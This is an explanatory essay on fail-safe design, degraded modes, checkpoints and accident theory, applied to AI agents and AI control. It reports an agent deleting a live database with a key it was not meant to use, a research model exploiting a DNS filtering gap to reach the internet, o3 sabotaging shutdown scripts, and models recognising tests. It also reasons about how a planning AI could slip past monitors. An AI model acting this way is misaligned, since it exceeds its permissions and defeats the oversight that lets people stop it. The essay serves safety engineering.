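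Graceful degradation is a compromise between stopping and carrying on as normal, in which the system drops some functions and keeps the most important ones. On an Airbus A320, for example, the flight control computers normally prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. After certain failures this protection disappears, and after further failures the stick moves the control surfaces directly, without the computers' corrections. If every flight control computer fails, the pilots can still use the rudder pedals and a wheel that adjusts the tail.

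A degraded mode can be difficult for the people who have to use it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic, and the autopilot and stall protection switched off. The aircraft could still fly, but a confused co-pilot held its nose up until it stalled, and all 228 people on board died. If a hospital's medication agent hands its work back to the nurses during a fault, the hospital depends on the nurses still knowing how to do that work.

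### The Simplex architecture

A complex controller may perform better than a simple one, but nobody can prove that it is safe. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to use both in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It is known as the Simplex architecture, and it works like this:

1. Engineers list the states that the system must never enter, such as touching a wall.
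2. They build a simple controller and verify that it works.
3. They calculate the recovery region, which is every state from which the simple controller can still keep the system out of trouble.
4. The complex controller runs the system. Before each command takes effect, a small program predicts where the command would lead.
5. If the predicted state is inside the recovery region, the command goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

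Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse robot towards a wall, and the simple controller does nothing except brake at 2 metres per second squared. At speed *v*, the robot needs *v*²/4 metres to stop, so the recovery region contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away. At 4 metres per second, the stopping distance is 4 metres.

The program checks ten times a second. When the wall is 4.3 metres away, the robot can still stop in time, but after another tenth of a second at the same speed it would be 3.9 metres away, which is too close. The simple controller therefore takes over at 4.3 metres and stops the robot 30 centimetres from the wall, and this guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network.

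The guarantee depends on the robot braking as hard as assumed. On a wet floor where it can slow by only 1 metre per second squared, it would hit the wall at about 2.7 metres per second. Engineers also have to verify the program that decides when to switch, because a fault in that program disables the protection.

Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose flight computers had a sophisticated main program and a simpler backup based on the older 747. In Uber's test car, Volvo's built-in brake could have served as a similar backup if the two companies had made it compatible with Uber's software.

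The method suits AI systems whose dangers depend on quantities people can measure, such as distance, speed or the dose of a drug. It is much harder to apply to an agent that answers email or edits a company's files, because nobody can specify every state from which a business can recover, and no simple program can finish the agent's job. The simple controller for such an agent is usually a rule that stops it and calls a person.

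### When stopping is dangerous

The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, shut down as designed when an earthquake struck on March 11, 2011. But the fuel in a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, at first about 6% or 7% of full power. The tsunami that followed knocked out the electricity for the cooling pumps, and three cores melted. Stopping the chain reaction was necessary, but the reactors would have been safe only if the pumps had kept running.

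A safe state can also be wrong for the situation. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the type of collision and tried to pull over, which is often the right thing to do after a crash. The woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

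### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Cars that each stop safely can also cause trouble as a group. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco (Hoodline, 2025), and driverless Waymo cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. According to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025), the cars also blocked main roads, and at least one city official said they got in the way of emergency vehicles.

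Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such lights on the day of the blackout. But in uncertain cases, a car may send the company's staff a request to confirm that it can go. An analysis by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, quotes Waymo as saying that the blackout caused a spike in these requests and that the backlog delayed some answers.

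Even a small overload can cause long delays. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two, so cars hardly wait. If a blackout raises the number to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait half an hour. Waiting for a person is a sensible response when one car can't resolve a situation, but it works poorly when many cars need help at the same time.

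Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car as a separate problem.

Waymo suspended its service that evening. A spokesperson told Mission Local (2025) that the company wanted emergency crews to have clear access, and the cars were back on the roads by Sunday afternoon. Smart Cities Dive reports that during the suspension Waymo had the cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Being parked is a much better safe state than being stopped in an intersection, but a car must still be able to drive to reach it. The company later began updating the whole fleet to give each car more information about regional power cuts.

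An earlier failure of this kind happened in June 2022, when dozens of Cruise's cars stopped in San Francisco's streets after they lost contact with a company server.

### A safe state for an agent halfway through a task

An agent can safely stop at any time if it only reads documents, but often not if it makes changes. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each old record as it goes. If someone halts it halfway, neither database is complete, and half of the customers may be unable to log in.

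Database designers solved part of this problem decades ago with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the power fails in the middle of a transaction, the database discards the partial changes when it restarts and returns to its earlier state, which is called rollback. The agent could also copy all the records, check the copy, switch the website over, and delete the old database a month later. Until that last step, the company could halt the agent and keep using the old records.

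Rollback doesn't work on anything that has left the company's systems. Nobody can unsend an email, and undoing a payment takes a refund, which the recipient may refuse. So it makes sense to leave irreversible steps as late as possible.

An agent on a long job can also save its progress at intervals, in what engineers call checkpoints. If it saves too rarely, a fault destroys a lot of work, and if it saves too often, it spends its time saving. Let *C* be the time one save takes and *M* the average time between faults. An agent that saves once every *t* minutes loses about *C*/*t* of its time to saving and *t*/(2*M*) to repeating work after faults. The total is smallest when

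*t* = √(2*CM*).

If a save takes one minute and a fault occurs every eight hours on average, the agent should save about every 31 minutes, and it loses roughly 6.5% of its time.

This formula assumes that somebody notices each fault immediately. If an agent misreads an instruction at ten o'clock and nobody realises until noon, every checkpoint since ten contains the mistake, so the company needs to keep older ones. The agent may also repeat actions it has already taken when it restarts. If it paid a supplier after its last checkpoint, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the bank reject any number it has already received.

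Companies can limit the damage further by expanding an agent's permissions in stages. The agent might start by reading files, then suggest changes, then make changes that someone can undo. It would get permission for irreversible actions only after a very long record of success.

For the riskiest steps, a system can ask a person to confirm. This helps only if the agent can't confirm the step itself and the person sees what is about to happen. "Delete 12,000 live customer records?" is a better prompt than "Continue?" Even then, a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look harmless. OpenAI says that checking individual actions is no longer enough for models that work alone for hours, days or weeks, because it doesn't show where the actions are leading.

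### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Another company, Railway, stored the data.

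According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk. It searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created that key for managing web addresses, but Railway's system also let the key delete live data, without asking for confirmation. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the deletion took about nine seconds.

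The backups didn't help because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. A damaged file could have been restored from them, but deleting the volume deleted them too. An independent backup has to be stored where the same command or access key can't reach it.

Both Crane and Railway say that the data were later restored. The agent's steps are less certain because the evidence for them is mainly Crane's account. The agent wrote the "confession" in the title after the deletion. A language model can write a plausible but false explanation of its own behaviour, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

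The agent made a bad decision, but a careless employee with the same key could have made it too. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway has since broadened a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. A delay seems to me better protection than a confirmation prompt in a case like this, because it works even if nobody is paying attention at the time. The main drawback is that a company may sometimes need to erase data immediately, for instance after a leak, and will need a separate way to do so that its agents can't use.

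### The Swedish television series

In October 2026 an AI agent was blamed for a loss it probably didn't cause. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to a server, where it deleted a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The episodes were fully edited and about five weeks from their premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI agent (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

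*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated the deletion and found that human error had caused it and no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to recut the season, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

TV4 has an interest in how the public sees the story and has not published the investigation in detail. Still, the account of a named executive who has seen the result is better evidence than anonymous sources, so human error is the more likely explanation. Many early headlines attributed the incident to AI, so a count of AI incidents based on news reports could easily include it.

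TV4's programme director also blamed a failed backup, without explaining publicly how it failed. Backups often fail unnoticed because people rarely need them. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts programmers' code, accidentally deleted its main database. There were no regular backups because the backup program had been failing, and nobody had noticed because the email system had rejected its warnings. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier. The only reliable way to know that a backup works is to restore from it now and then.

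### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top AI models. It had been training a research model to search for information, which the model was supposed to do using a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), on September 20 the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. It used the gap to reach the live internet and a public chatbot.

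In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, Fortune (2026) described the company's new procedure, which required staff to pause a training run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. This rule is fail-safe because the run stops when staff are unsure.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that, in September, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule should have ended the run about two hours sooner.

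OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It said its safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model "could not access the live internet". It planned to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more security testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes its defences since then, which include keeping models in closed environments during training.

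### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself goes down.

OpenAI's Control Room works rather like Westinghouse's second brake. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a job must repeatedly request more output from the model as it runs, and the software that runs the model checks each time whether the job still has permission. The software refuses if someone has marked the job as stopped. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again. The model therefore stops when a permission is lost, instead of running on as it would if a shutdown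 command were lost.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that saves the software from checking each one again. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. Thirty-five seconds is a big improvement on two and a half hours, but the PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, so being able to halt an agent can't replace limits on what it may do. Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop a program that the model has already started on another computer.

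A fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research at once, which would be expensive but probably safe. The same design would be a poor choice for a model that thousands of hospitals depend on, because a sudden halt could do more harm than the fault. OpenAI's public services use separate systems for shutting models down.

### Whether a capable system would resist

All of this assumes that the system lets people stop it. A train has no reason to keep its brakes off, but a system that plans ahead to achieve a goal might. Being switched off would probably prevent it from achieving the goal, so avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, even if the system doesn't fear death or value its own survival.

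Some evidence suggests that AI models can resist being shut down. Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow it. Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script even when instructed to prioritise shutdown over everything else.

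One way to keep a system from resisting shutdown is to change its goals. Suppose a system gets 10 points for finishing a task and none for being shut down. If its designers instead give it 10 points for being shut down as well, it gains nothing by resisting. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong developed this idea, and the 2015 paper *Corrigibility* examined its weaknesses. If the shutdown bonus is too large, the system will try to get itself shut down. Even if the bonus is exactly right, the system has no reason to keep its shutdown switch working or to include one in any other system it builds.

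*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows that a system that is uncertain about what people want can benefit from letting them switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting an owner who knows the plan's value decide is worth 6 on average, because the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one.

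The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and the owner less reliable. If the owner makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, deferring is still worth 4 points. But if the robot is 90% sure of its plan, going ahead is worth 8 and deferring only 7, so it would rather ignore the owner. This is worrying because a very capable system may well be confident, and it may be right that people make mistakes.

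Checkpoints may also reduce an agent's reason to resist being halted. If it can expect to resume its task the next day, allowing the halt sets it back only a day. Checkpoints don't reduce this incentive when people halt the agent because they reject its goal.

The remaining defence is to put the switch where the system can't reach it, as Control Room does by refusing the next request. This doesn't depend on the model's goals, so it is the most useful of these defences for now. But it works only while the model depends on OpenAI's computers and can't alter the software that checks permissions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the systems built to contain them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.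 OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training, but the tests could reveal only the weaknesses those models could find.

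## Accidents in which no component is broken

Redundancy, monitoring and safe failure modes mostly deal with parts that break. Researchers in two schools of safety research argue that this focus leaves out an important kind of accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems small failures will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that a system can cause a disaster even when every part meets its specification.

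### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* classifies systems by how their parts interact and how tightly those parts are coupled. On an assembly line, a stoppage at one station affects the next, and everyone can see why. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that operators can't see or quickly understand.

In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and no chance to change the order. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a class can wait a week if the lecturer falls ill.

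Perrow expected that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, failures would interact and spread before anyone understood them. He called this a system accident, or a "normal" one, because the possibility is built into the system, however rarely it happens. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts but about 3.9 million groups of four, so engineers can study every part and perhaps every pair, but not every group of four.

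### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, as intended, but its fuel kept producing heat. Rising pressure opened a relief valve on the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The valve should have closed again almost immediately, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

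A light in the control room correctly showed that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They also had no instrument for measuring the water level around the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser. This normally worked because the vessel around the core was always full. But as the pressure fell, water near the core boiled, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser, raising the level there while the core was losing water.

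Emergency pumps had automatically started to add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill up, so they switched off one pump and turned the other down. About 100 alarms sounded within minutes. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and about half of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the roughly two million people nearby received an average radiation dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

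In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counted four failures in the case, each of which the operators could easily have handled separately. The combination misled the operators, who made things worse by following their training.

Three Mile Island is weaker evidence that such accidents are unavoidable. The President's Commission on the accident found that the operators' training was deficient. The fault that probably stopped the pumps had occurred at least twice before. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back the emergency water while a relief valve was stuck open, but nobody warned the crew at Three Mile Island. After 1979 the NRC required better training and instruments, and no commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since.

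Perrow accepted that the plant's owners did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but thought that one would have happened eventually anyway. This claim is difficult to test. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) counts an accident as normal only if everyone tried very hard to be safe, which rules out Chernobyl and Fukushima. Investigators find negligence after most disasters, so very few can serve as evidence for or against the theory.

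The two dimensions are more useful than the prediction because they suggest what designers can change. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) objects that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also simplify a system, loosen its coupling or remove a dangerous material. They don't have to foresee every accident, since a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink.

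### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

A valve did break at Three Mile Island, but Leveson's approach also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. It treats safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem", a phrase from her book that the blog post *System safety* (2018) quotes. The aim is to keep a system within certain limits, whatever might push it outside them.

Mars Polar Lander was due to land on December 3, 1999, but the signals that NASA expected after the landing never came. An investigation at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reconstructed the most likely cause in JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*:

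1. About 1,500 metres above the surface, the lander unfolded its three legs. Each had a sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the unfolding usually set the sensor off for 5 to 33 milliseconds.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked the sensors for faults. The false signals had ended a minute earlier, so the sensors passed.
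4. The software could now stop the engines. It still had the record of a touchdown, so it stopped them at once.
5. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

The engineers had good reasons for each feature. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of landing, or the lander might tip over. The engineers also knew about the false signals, and the requirements for the whole system prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was near the ground. But the document the programmers worked from didn't include that requirement. One extra line of code, which the team for the next lander added, would have cleared the false record.

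A full test might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired wrongly during the test. According to NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), nobody repeated it with the correct wiring. To save money, the project had also chosen not to have the lander send data during its descent, so other causes remain possible, according to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. In two later trials on a similar lander, at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to stop the engines.

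Dulac and colleagues write that the legs and the software performed correctly, which is true if "correctly" means according to the written specification. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what people intended, so by their definition the software failed and the specification contained the fault. Under either definition, testing the software against its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the missing requirement concerned how the legs and the engines worked together.

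This pattern is common in spaceflight. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examined five losses, including Ariane 5, and found that in most of them the parts had met their specifications.

### Tracing unsafe control actions

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, defines a controller as a person, organisation or program that makes decisions. Control actions are the ways a controller influences a process, and feedback is the information it receives about that process.

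Suppose a company has an AI agent that deletes old customer records every hour. When the company's lawyers need a record as evidence, they add it to a list of records on hold. The agent checks a copy of this list, which a program updates every night.

The analysis starts with the loss the company wants to avoid, which is the destruction of evidence, and the hazard that could lead to it, which is the deletion of a record on hold. The engineers then draw the control structure. The lawyers control the list, the list limits the agent, and the agent controls the archive. For each control action, they ask how it could be unsafe:

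| Way of being unsafe | Example for the action "delete" |
|---|---|
| The controller takes the action | The agent deletes a record on hold |
| The controller doesn't take it | The agent keeps a record that the law requires the company to erase |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent deletes a record before its copy of the list is up to date |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent continues after a lawyer has cancelled the clean-up |

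Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, a lawyer puts a record on hold at noon, and the agent deletes it at one o'clock, before the nightly update. The lawyer used the list properly, the update ran on schedule, and the agent followed its instructions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI in general, that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly.

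A more capable agent would make the same mistake if it had the same outdated list. The remedy is a constraint on the whole system, such as a rule that the archive accepts a deletion only after checking the live list.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most capable AI systems. One of its constraints requires safeguards to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities at all times. This aim is sensible but much harder to enforce than a rule about a list, because nobody can measure those capabilities exactly.

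General-purpose agents also make the diagram harder to draw. Mars Polar Lander's software could send only a fixed set of commands, whereas an agent that can write and run programs can do almost anything its access allows. The PocketOS agent used a key meant for managing web addresses to delete a live database. An analyst who listed only the agent's intended actions would have missed the deletion.

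### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited them with a shared commitment to safety, freedom for junior staff to act, careful study of near misses, and overlapping checks. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops the aircraft.

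*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system must together work as a high-reliability organisation.

Dulac and colleagues reply that aircraft carriers don't refute Perrow, because they are loosely coupled. The researchers who studied carriers visited in peacetime, when a carrier could delay a landing or divert the aircraft. Air traffic controllers, another common example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A company that runs an agent on urgent work may have no such slack.

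Some of the habits should still apply to AI systems. Junior sailors can abort a landing but not order one, so a mistaken decision usually only causes a delay. The same reasoning supports letting any employee pause an AI agent.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. That history seemed to favor the optimists, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no accident with a weapon had ever caused a nuclear explosion.

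Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook what was apparently a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots started to taxi nuclear-armed fighters for take-off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

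In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the missile warning station at Thule, Greenland. It had been circling there as a backup, so that its crew could report whether the station still existed if communications with it failed. If a bomb had gone off, the backup could have produced the evidence of an attack that it was meant to check.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow credits Sagan with showing how rivalries between groups weakened training and kept people from learning from accidents, though Perrow is not a neutral judge of work that supports his own theory.

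The history does not settle the dispute. An optimist can describe each near miss as a safeguard that worked, and the absence of an accidental nuclear war is only weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 45 years without one would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about one every 15 years.

### Where AI agents fall

Perrow's own examples make it easier to see where different uses of AI belong:

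| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Most manufacturing; a model that sorts letters for clerks to check the next day | A dam; a model that rejects faulty parts on a fast production line |
| **Complex interactions** | A university; an agent that drafts a report for colleagues to revise | A nuclear plant; several agents that make payments and edit live databases without review |

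Most agents are complex by Perrow's criteria, which include limited understanding, indirect information, feedback loops and shared connections. Nobody fully understands a model's weights. An agent gets information about its surroundings only through its tools, its earlier output affects its later steps, and thousands of agents may run on one model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that treating a large model as a single component hides this complexity, because the model combines a vast number of parts, inputs and human choices.

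Coupling depends more on how a company sets up the agent. If deletions at PocketOS had taken two days and the backups had been stored elsewhere, the same agent could have made the same decision and caused little harm.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2018 that AI systems are prone to normal accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists Maas's reasons as the systems' complexity, opacity and speed, their designers' competing objectives, and races between developers. The book suggests remedies such as interpretable models, limits on autonomy and speed, and less use of AI in functions that society depends on.

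Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's field. Its main point is that model design alone cannot make an AI system safe, because harm also depends on the people and institutions around the system.

According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), decentralising a system reduces coupling but increases complexity. If a company replaces one powerful agent with ten that have narrow permissions, a single mistake can do less damage, but 45 pairs of agents can now misunderstand each other.

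### Failures among interacting agents

Even very simple programs can fail together. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were offering a book about flies for more than a million dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other's set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because that seller did not own the book and would have to buy a copy to fill an order. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the prices by

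0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

With each program repricing once a day, prices rose more than tenfold in ten days, and the higher one reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody stepped in. Each program did what its owner wanted and would have worked perfectly in a test against a competitor with a fixed price. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral.

Agents based on language models can fail together in more ways than agents that exchange only numbers, because they also exchange instructions and explanations. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in seven systems of cooperating agents. Some came from poor instructions or weak checking of the result. Others arose between agents, for example when one didn't pass on information that another needed. Such a failure is easy to miss when testing either agent alone.

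*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for assessments of whole systems for this reason. Assessors should check whether a critical system still works as intended after a human error, an insider's attack or the failure of a part. They should also examine the risks that arise when several AI systems and people interact, and how a company responds when it discovers worrying behaviour, since some companies might play down a warning to protect other priorities instead of acting on it quickly.

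Few AI organisations undergo such audits, and methods for managing groups of agents are still at the research stage. But the same document concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This conclusion is closer to the President's Commission's view of Three Mile Island than to Perrow's.

### Faults that plan

The most serious objection to borrowing from engineering is that a misaligned AI system might wait to misbehave until nobody is watching, whereas ordinary faults, such as a stuck valve, involve no planning.

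Suppose an agent could cause harm in 1,000 equally likely ways, and a monitor covers 990 of them. A random fault gets past the monitor 1% of the time, but a system that intends harm and knows the ten gaps gets past it every time. If the system doesn't know where the gaps are, it has to guess, and the monitor still has a 99% chance of catching its first attempt.

A planning system could also search for the rare combinations of failures that Perrow worried about, as an attacker would search for the few circuit breakers that would black out a city if opened.

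There is already evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that when Apollo Research evaluated Claude 4.6, the model often mentioned that it was probably in a test, and Apollo concluded that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Recognising a test removes one obstacle to deceiving the testers, though it is far from planning to deceive them.

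The methods differ in how much they depend on faults being blind:

| Method | Against a system that plans |
|---|---|
| Counting successes in tests | Weak, because the system may behave well only in tests |
| Voting among copies | Weak, because the copies may share the same aim |
| Monitoring | Useful as long as the system can't predict or influence the checks |
| Analysis of unsafe control actions | Useful if analysts also ask what the system could do on purpose |
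| Delays and separate backups | Useful as long as the system can't shorten the delay or reach the backups |
| Limits on access and an outside stop switch | Useful as long as the system can't change them |

The last three are the most robust because they don't depend on why the system acts. If the archive itself checks the live list before every deletion, it will protect evidence both from an agent with outdated information and from one trying to destroy it. This works only if the agent can't edit the list or the program that checks it.

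Engineers can also replace random test faults with planned ones. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a capable model was trying to hide flaws in the code it wrote, and they looked for the strategies that would work best against their safeguards. A weaker, trusted model flagged suspicious code, and people could inspect only a few samples. Planned faults give a more realistic estimate of how safeguards would perform against a misaligned model, but a more capable model might find a strategy the testers missed.

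Ordinary engineering would still matter if a system did plan, because the system would need a weakness to exploit, and many weaknesses are ordinary faults. OpenAI's research model reached the internet in September 2026 through a gap in a filter, and it kept running because an automatic shutdown failed. Closing the gap and repairing the shutdown make another incident less likely, whether or not the model has aims of its own.
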